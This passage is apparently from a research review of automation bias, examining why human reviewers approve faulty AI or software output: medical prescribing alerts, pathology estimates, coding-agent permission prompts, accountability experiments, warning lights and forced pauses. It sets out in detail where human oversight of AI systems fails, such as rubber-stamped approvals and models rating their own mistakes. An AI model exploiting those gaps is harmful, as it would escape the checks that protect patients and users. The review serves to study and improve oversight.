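- Arizona's HB 2175, which applies from mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

The Medicare Advantage rules don't cover ordinary employer plans, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

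None of the three sets a minimum review time. Signing 50 denials at once would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement, but an insurer could show doctors the same claims one at a time, with the same two codes and a button. To detect that, an auditor would need to know whether the doctor opened the patient's record, how long it stayed open, and how often the doctor rejected the software's recommendation.

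## Telling undue trust apart from overload and haste

Employers often introduce AI drafting tools to get more work out of the same people, so reviewers start receiving machine-written drafts just as their workload grows and they have less time for each draft. He and colleagues studied one such company, which told its engineers to double their merged changes. If reviewers at a company like this miss more errors afterwards, we can't tell from its records whether they trusted the AI too much or had too much to read. Rising approvals on GitHub may partly reflect a backlog, and Cigna's doctors had reasons to sign quickly whatever they thought of the software.

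### Crossing advice with workload

To separate the causes, researchers can randomly give people no advice, correct advice or incorrect advice, and give half of each group a light workload and half a heavy one. If the advice is a draft, the no-advice group does the task from scratch.

In an invented example, the six groups make errors in these shares of cases:

| Workload | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
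|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Heavy | 20% | 8% | 55% |

Three quantities explain how errors rise from 10% in the first group to 55% in the last:

- Automation bias is the increase in errors with wrong advice over no advice at the same workload. Under a light workload it is 30 − 10 = 20 points.
- The workload effect is the increase in errors under a heavy workload when nobody gets advice, or 20 − 10 = 10 points.
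- The interaction is what remains, or 55 − 10 − 20 − 10 = 15 points.

The interaction is positive because busy people follow wrong advice more often. Automation bias rises from 20 points under a light workload to 35 under a heavy one.

Field data usually cover only a light workload before the AI was introduced and a heavy one afterwards. Between these two conditions, errors rise by 45 points on cases where the AI is wrong. A manager who attributes the whole rise to either the AI or the workload is ignoring the other.

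The groups with right advice matter too. Without them, a remedy that made people reject all advice would look like a success.

Whether workload and advice interact can depend on whether errors are compared as ratios or in percentage points. In the example, a heavy workload doubles errors without advice and multiplies them by 1.8 with wrong advice, so a researcher who compared ratios would not conclude that workload amplifies automation bias. Percentage points are more useful here because they measure the additional wrong decisions.

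### Medical students prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues used nearly this design in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference.

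For three patients the prescribing software gave no alerts, and for three it gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. For the other three it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. The researchers also varied the workload. Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some simple cases, a dose calculation interrupted the students while they were looking up a drug.

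The table shows how often students prescribed the dangerous medicine.

| Case | No alerts | Right alert | Wrong alert | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 33.3 points |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5 points |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 26.7 points |

Automation bias was large in every row. Without alerts, interruptions raised the miss rate by 8.9 points and complexity raised it by 2.5, though both increases could be due to chance. Wrong alerts raised the miss rate by 8.8 points less with interruptions and 6.7 points less with complexity, so if anything, they did slightly less harm under the heavier workload.

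False alerts had an even larger effect. In simple cases, students left out the safe medicine 69.2% of the time when the software flagged it, compared with 3.3% when there were no alerts. In complex cases, the rate was higher without alerts (12.5%) but not with them (64.2%).

These results don't show that overload is harmless. Students had no time limit, so they could cope with complex cases by taking longer. They spent a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex case, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simple one. The miss rate also had little room to rise, since 79% of students already missed the dangerous medicine in simple cases with a wrong alert. A 15-point interaction with complexity would have required almost everyone to miss it in the complex ones. Even ignoring that ceiling, the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval for the interaction of −23 to +10 points.

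The effect of interruptions may also be larger than measured. Students were interrupted only when they opened the drug reference, and the analysis excluded cases where they didn't open it, including 36 of the 120 without alerts. So the interrupted students were probably more careful than average.

It is less clear that the students' trust was undue. In simple cases, they prescribed a dangerous medicine or left out a safe one 0.49 times per case without alerts, 0.12 times with correct alerts and 1.48 times with wrong ones. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and students behaved the same way whatever the alerts' accuracy, alerts would reduce the total harm in these cases as long as they were wrong in fewer than about 27% of them. In the experiment, alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them, but the instructions described them as highly accurate with occasional mistakes. Students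 who believed this had good reason to rely on the alerts, although they had also been told always to double-check.

### Less effort rather than too much work

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a lower cognitive load, meaning less mental effort, than those who caught it. If overload had caused the misses, their load should have been higher. The analysis found no such difference in load between students who obeyed a false alert and those who didn't.

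Judging by the logs, alerts also seem to have replaced checking. In cases where students opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were right. When the alerts were wrong, fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine, and those who didn't look it up were more likely to prescribe it.

However, the researchers didn't assign effort at random. A student who notices a dangerous combination has more to think about, which could raise their cognitive load and make them spend longer in the reference. The same problem affects the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect.

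In the analysis, 35% of students without alerts and 46% of those given wrong alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine even though they had opened the page that warned against it. More time would not necessarily have helped them.

Students also seemed to hurry through complex cases, even though they had no deadline. They spent a third of their time in the reference in simple cases but only a fifth in complex ones. Applied to the median case, these shares give about 18 seconds of reading per medicine in simple cases and 8 in complex ones. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with averages from a subset of cases. Still, a fast review isn't by itself evidence that someone was short of time.

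### When the output is hard to check

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes older research that linked complacency to doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested that view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found that people doing a single task also showed automation bias, typically when they were diagnosing rather than monitoring and the machine's output was hard to verify.

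Reviewers can approve a draft because it is hard to check, which is a separate cause from trust and volume. A reviewer with one draft and a free afternoon may doubt the draft and still approve it, because checking it would mean reading a long record or redoing an analysis. Lijo's model represents this difficulty as a high value of *k*, the average time it takes to find an error. An observer could easily mistake the approval for trust.

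The work of checking a draft can also grow much faster than the draft itself. A medicine may be dangerous when paired with another medicine on the list or with a fact about the patient. A simple case in the prescribing experiment has 12 such pairs and a complex one has 100. Students spent only about twice as long on the complex cases, yet without alerts they missed the dangerous medicine about equally often in both, so they were probably not working through the pairs in either.

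The review can't establish that automation bias is caused by output being hard to verify, because it compares different tasks in different studies, and tasks whose output is hard to verify are often hard to do unaided as well. Few of the studies reported a significance test against people working without the machine. The prescribing experiment varied complexity within one task and found no increase in automation bias when the task was more complex.

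Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load to reduce automation bias. This seems to conflict with the later finding that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less load. Both could be true if people skip checks that look demanding and so never experience the effort. An experiment could test this by making the same error quicker to verify for some people and seeing whether they check more often.

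### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Time pressure is closer to what most people mean by haste. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

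Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system rather than planted answers. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of genetic test.

The experts moved to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. In 29 of these they went from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 38 from a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 happened under time pressure and 19 without it, so there was no sign that haste made the experts abandon correct answers more often.

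The resulting rate of 7% is easy to misread because it is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong. If 140 of them had combined a right first answer with wrong advice, the experts would have given in in 27% of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues also had no group that made both estimates without AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later with no prompting, so some of the 38 changes would probably have happened anyway.

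Time pressure may have made the harmful changes worse. The experts' final answers in those cases were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +21 points.

There is better evidence that experts leaned more on the AI when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's figure. An expert who first said 20%, then saw the AI's 40% and answered 30%, moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

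Some of that increase may not be reliance on the AI. The measure counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's figure, so it can rise because hurried estimates are more erratic. And if hurry makes experts' own estimates worse, it is sensible for them to give more weight to the AI's.

Averaged over all the images, the AI seems to have softened the effect of haste.

| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
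|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The countdown raised the average error by 1.7 points without AI and by 0.5 points with it, though the difference between these two increases could be due to chance (p = 0.46). The AI columns mix good and bad advice, so the table shows the net effect of the tool under time pressure rather than automation bias.

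A ten-second countdown for one image is also an imperfect substitute for a busy day, because it doesn't reproduce the fatigue of reading many cases. Pathologists normally make this kind of estimate quickly, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases.

### A language model under a deadline

The prescribing alerts and the tumour estimates were short pieces of advice, whereas a language model can draft a whole document. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents of varying reliability and write an essay justifying a decision. Participants could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

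With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start.

The experiment can't measure automation bias, because participants were given no deliberately wrong advice and were writing essays rather than approving drafts. But reviewers of AI drafts start with the machine's version, as participants with early access could. If reviewers behave like those participants, extra time may do little unless they spend some of it on the source material before reading the draft.

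### What people say about approving in a rush

Interviews can show which causes people notice in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents, which prompt the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. All of the evidence is self-reported.

Several interviewees blamed lack of time. One, who had three hours to deliver something, described having the agent generate the code, then testing and shipping it without reading anything. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

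Others blamed the number of requests. One of them described both overload ("There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests") and habituation (after a series of similar requests, "I stopped caring").

Among the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 42% said they sometimes stopped reading or skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. That answer combined all three reasons, so the survey doesn't show how common each was.

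Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The high approval rate may also mean that most requests are harmless.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their programming experiment, and some distinguished haste from trust. One became "more mindless" when rushing, because the work had to get done even at lower quality. Another checked the AI's work at first and then stopped, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

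These accounts show that both experiences occur, but not how many errors each causes. A deadline is easier to report than a gradual loss of attention, and it is a more respectable excuse. One interviewee who had noticed carelessness when busy added that it might go unrecognised at the time.

### More time or better information

Wrong advice can cause many errors even when people are not overloaded. The prescribing students had no deadline, yet they missed far more errors with wrong alerts than with no alerts. Pathologists abandoned correct answers as often without a countdown as with one. Lyell and Coiera's review also supports this.

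The studies conflict on whether a heavier workload increases undue trust. In the prescribing experiment it didn't. The pathologists relied somewhat more on the AI when hurried, but they didn't change right answers to wrong ones more often. Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier experiments in which people relied more on a machine under time pressure and others in which they relied on it less. None of these experiments tested a professional reviewing long AI-written drafts at the end of a full day, when workload seems most likely to affect trust.

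Undue trust and overload call for different remedies. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer drafts or more time, while one who trusts the machine too much needs better information about when it is wrong. In another invented example, reviewers at each of two hospitals approve 55% of wrong drafts under a heavy workload. Hospital A has the same numbers as the first example, while at hospital B workload accounts for nearly all of the wrong approvals.

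| Share of cases with an error | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft, heavy workload | 55% | 55% |
| No draft, heavy workload | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong draft, light workload | 30% | 15% |
| No draft, light workload | 10% | 10% |

If better information completely removed automation bias, errors on these cases would fall by 35 points at hospital A and by 5 at hospital B. Lightening the workload would cut them by 25 points at A and by 40 at B. The two reductions at A can't be added together because each includes the same 15-point interaction, so doing both would cut errors by 45 points rather than 60.

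A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can waste most of the effort. A reviewer who badly underestimates the error rate will stop checking early however much time the employer allows, and knowing the true rate doesn't much help a reviewer who has 30 seconds per draft.

An employer could find out which hospital it resembles by giving some randomly chosen reviewers a shorter queue for a few weeks and withholding the AI draft from a random sample of cases. Independent experts would then have to recheck a sample of the finished work from each group, including enough cases where the AI was wrong.

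## Whether being held accountable makes people check

Employers and regulators hope that making a named person answer for each draft will make that person careful. Unlike lighter queues or better information, this costs almost nothing. The signatures of Cigna's medical directors show that it doesn't always work, and a few experiments have tested when it does.

### Students who expected to justify themselves

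The best-known experiments come from a group of psychologists who worked with NASA on automation in aircraft. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes a typical task. Eighty students flew a simple simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times.

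Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

These students underestimated the machine, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling them its true reliability would therefore have given them no reason to check more, which makes a remedy that works on motivation more plausible.

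In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested such a remedy on students doing a similar task. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or their tracking of a moving target. Another group had nothing to justify. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

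So it matters what people have to answer for. An insurer that sends its doctors a monthly count of cleared cases holds them accountable for something closer to speed than to accuracy.

A smaller experiment also found a benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friend from enemy in a combat simulation, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who weren't held accountable. This support is modest because each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

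### Pilots who already had a licence to lose

Professionals may respond differently, because their jobs already make them accountable. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect.

The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier account of paired experiments, reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

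The pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable, so the findings don't establish that organisations should cultivate a sense of accountability instead of imposing it. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and a pilot who has just checked everything may feel more accountable. The lack of an effect from imposed accountability is also hard to interpret, since pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and answering to a researcher as well may have little effect on how much they check.

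The pilots often "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were not there. This is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers explaining themselves later, because they may sincerely describe checks they never made.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found the opposite mismatch between feeling and behaviour. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. Those expecting an interview played differently but did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. The game had no machine output to verify, so the study is weak evidence about checking, but it suggests that a questionnaire about felt accountability is a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

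### The conditions for accountability to improve judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must also care about accuracy, judge how people reached a decision more than how it turned out, know something about the subject, and have a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

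An ordinary sign-off only partly meets the first condition. Doctors know before they open a draft that they will be accountable for it, but they expect to explain themselves only if something goes wrong and someone notices. Knowing in advance matters because people who learn only after a decision that they must justify it tend to look for reasons to defend it.

The second condition is usually not met. When people know their audience's opinion, it is easiest to adopt it. Wilkins objects that people usually know what real audiences, such as managers and voters, think. A reviewer whose employer bought the drafting tool to save time can easily guess that the employer would like the draft approved.

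Sign-off meets the condition about process least well. The record normally shows who signed and when, but not which sources the reviewer opened. If a patient is harmed, the inquiry starts from the outcome, so a reviewer who checked carefully but missed a subtle error may look as bad as one who didn't read the draft. A careless reviewer whose drafts happened to be right never has to explain anything.

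A sign-off could come much closer to these conditions. A hospital could tell doctors that a colleague from another department will pick some of their approved notes at random each month and ask how they checked them. The doctors would know about the reviews in advance, would not know what the colleague thought of the notes, and would have to explain how they checked them even when the patient was fine. But Lerner and Tetlock's evidence came mostly from people justifying their judgements to other people, so it may not carry over fully to reviewing a machine's drafts.

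### Scrutiny that reduced reliance without improving it

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people who had to sign for AI-drafted work with people who did not. The closest is *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), which varied whether someone would look at how much participants had relied on an AI.

Almog paid 220 Americans to classify 50 blurred images. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus for accuracy. Half knew the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

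| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The people under review relied on the AI less and did worse, although they had the same financial reason to be accurate. They did not spend significantly longer on either stage of the task.

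The people under review also seem to have been poor at choosing which recommendations to reject. Participants' first answers were right about 47% of the time, and the AI disagreed with them in about 55% of rounds. When it disagreed, switching to its answer raised the chance of being correct by roughly 69 percentage points on average (38 ÷ 55). If the people under review had chosen their extra rejections at random, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.1 points. It fell by 2.7 points, so scrutiny made them reject more advice but barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad.

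This is roughly what Lerner and Tetlock would predict, since the caller was interested in how often people used the AI, not how they decided. Blurred pictures also leave little to verify, and people who took longer over them were slightly less accurate. Extra effort could help more when a reviewer has a patient's record to consult.

Accountability can also make people more likely to agree with the software. Almog cites evidence from Albright (2024) that an algorithm's recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly. If colleagues will forgive an error that the software also made, agreeing with the software is the safest choice for the reviewer.

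### Feeling responsible for an AI's mistake

Some recent experiments measure how responsible people feel, which is only indirect evidence of whether they check. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of automation bias in personnel selection, raises the possibility that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine, as they tend to when they share it with colleagues.

Vignettes suggest the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people imagined approving loans with either an AI or a colleague and getting a bad outcome. They took more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI. This makes sense if people think someone must be responsible and software can't be. But it is easy to accept blame for an imagined loan, and people who do so may not read a real application more closely.

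The feeling seems to depend on having a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

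People with one option felt much less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, among whom there was no significant difference. People with one option did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Many approval screens offer a similar choice. A reviewer who can technically refuse a draft, but has no time to write another and no way to look up the facts, is closer to the group with one option than it may seem.

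Restricting the choice also had an advantage. The AI was always right in the first nine emergencies, so only the group with a single option made significantly better decisions in them. If a machine is that reliable, a person who feels responsible may add nothing to safety.

### Professionals overseeing a biased algorithm

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants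 they chose had performed.

A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs about equally often. When the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

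The biased advice still affected the results. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI they showed no preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Oversight therefore failed in two ways, because people discarded much of the useful advice and still adopted some of the bias.

The experiment did not vary accountability, so it can't show whether having to justify each choice would have helped. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Asking them to answer to that employer might only have strengthened this tendency. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends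 giving decision-makers data on their own performance and shifting from individual oversight to a system that addresses both human and machine bias.

### Who absorbs the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can be wrongly held accountable for the failure of a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public accounts focused on the operators.

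Courts will face a version of this problem with AI, because software can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests this with 199 mock jurors. They first divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learn that the AI is not a legal person and divide the fault again among the other three. The experiment also covers rules with a "liability cliff", under which a party that reaches 51% of the fault can owe the victim the full damages. Under such a rule, moving the AI's share of the fault to its user could multiply what the user has to pay.

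Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar criticism of lawmakers. Green examined 41 policies and found that they were written on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. Requiring oversight also makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets vendors and agencies escape accountability. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

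The EU AI Act goes a little further than requiring oversight. It explicitly mentions automation bias, and providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Awareness alone would not have helped the students in the flight simulator, who already knew that their aid made mistakes.

### The case for liability

The reply to Elish and Green is that liability works when someone traces errors back to the person who approved them. Elish's argument is mainly about fairness, and even an unfair threat can make a reviewer check more carefully. A reviewer who faces no personal consequences and bears only a small part of the harm from an error has little reason to check at all.

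Some evidence supports the idea that accountability makes people check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much over-reliance on AI to badly aligned incentives. It found in an experiment that dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved performance, while static incentives led people to chase the reward at the expense of the task. These incentives were rewards, not legal penalties, so they are only indirect support. Almog cites research on professional tennis umpires, whose mistakes a ball-tracking system can expose in front of the crowd within seconds. This exposure can improve their performance, although it also made some kinds of mistake worse for them than others.

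Most escaped errors don't come to light so quickly, and Lijo's model shows how much that matters. In the earlier example, 10% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to each escaped error. Adding a penalty equivalent to 540 minutes for each escaped error that someone traces would make the reviewer bear the full 600 minutes for those errors.

| Escaped errors traced to the reviewer | Time the reviewer has reason to spend | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
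|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 10 |
| 10% | 3.7 minutes | 4.8 |
| 50% | 9.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| All | 12.3 minutes | 0.85 |

An employer that traces only one error in ten could get the same care with a penalty ten times as large, equal to 90 hours of the reviewer's time for each traced error. That is a harsh punishment for missing an error that a careful reviewer would sometimes miss too, and it falls only on reviewers whose errors happen to be traced. Tracing more errors allows a milder penalty and is fairer to the reviewer.

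Penalizing reviewers for approving bad drafts but not for holding up good ones also gives them a reason to object too often.

Liability also doesn't give reviewers more time. Naito argues that review becomes nominal when the work persistently needs more hours of checking than are available. A reviewer who receives 60 drafts a day and should spend 12.3 minutes on each needs 738 minutes, but an eight-hour day has 480. However large the penalty, this reviewer can only refuse to sign some of the drafts or sign them without a proper check. If the employer punishes refusals, the reviewer will sign without checking properly.

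## Warnings, forced pauses and planted test errors

Liability gives reviewers a reason to look for errors but no hint about which drafts contain them. An on-screen warning might provide that hint, and a forced pause might make reviewers think before they accept a draft. Employers can also plant errors in drafts to see which reviewers catch them.

### A traffic light next to the AI's advice

In the 2025 diagnosis trial in Pakistan, planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' average scores by 14 percentage points. Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

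A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three language models would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

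The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the warnings helped when the advice was wrong or whether they did harm when it was right. Very different combinations of these two effects could produce the same average, and the difference would matter a great deal in a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong.

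| Possible effect of the warnings | Wrong advice | Right advice | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help equally with all advice | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| They help only with wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| They also make physicians doubt right advice | +20.2 | −5 | −3.7 |

The trial can't show which part of the warning worked either, because every physician in the treated group got both the accuracy figure and the light. Testing them separately would require four groups: one with neither, one with only the figure, one with only the light, and one with both. The accuracy figure may even have done harm, because it probably made the advice look more reliable than it was. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, while ChatGPT presumably scored much better than 50% on standard tests.

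It is also unclear whether the light made physicians check more carefully. A red light is a second opinion from three other readings of the case, and a physician can act on it by discarding the advice without examining it. Giving some physicians lights of random colours would help to distinguish checking the advice from simply discarding it. If these physicians also looked things up more often, the light would be prompting them to check, regardless of the information it carried.

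### When the light is wrong

The trial probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. One of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice. In the trial it rated text in which the researchers had planted errors, but in ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes. A model that has misread a case may well misread it again when rating its answer, and all three models could misread a misleading case. Omissions would be a particular problem, because the language models that Fox and colleagues tested were bad at detecting them.

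People may then be worse off than with no light, just as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did worse with wrong alerts than with none.

In an invented example, 10% of drafts are wrong. Without a light, a reviewer reads every draft and misses half of the errors, so 5 errors escape per 100 drafts. With a light, the reviewer studies the red drafts closely, misses only a tenth of their errors, and approves everything else unread. If the light turns red for a share *s* of the wrong drafts, then

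escaped errors per 100 drafts = 10 × (1 − *s*) + 10 × *s* × 0.1 = 10 − 9*s*.

A warning light that catches 80% of wrong drafts reduces escaped errors from 5 to 2.8, but one that catches only 40% increases them to 6.4. The light increases escaped errors if it catches less than about 56% of wrong drafts. Measuring the share it catches requires rechecking some of the drafts it passed.

The colour rule in the trial offers some protection, because one model at 99% is enough to turn a green light orange. But if nearly every draft is orange, reviewers learn little from the colour and will probably stop looking at it.

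### Answering before the machine does

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves when they make a decision, such as a checklist or a forced pause. Medicine and aviation used these steps long before chatbots existed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps reduce over-reliance on AI.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the scored questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

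| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion scored 41 points lower than people without AI. Forced engagement reduced that gap to 22 points.

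Forced engagement made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its answer immediately and 67% of the time with forced engagement. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forced engagement lowers overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong, and most employers would hope for an error rate well below that.

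Answering first, waiting and clicking a button gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes this result as people often finding such designs "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The average ratings in the original study were milder. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forced engagement and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forced versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult.

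People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, which is better evidence of a conflict between how pleasant a safeguard is and how well it works. But people who trust a system are more likely to follow it whatever its design, so this doesn't show that an effective safeguard has to be unpleasant.

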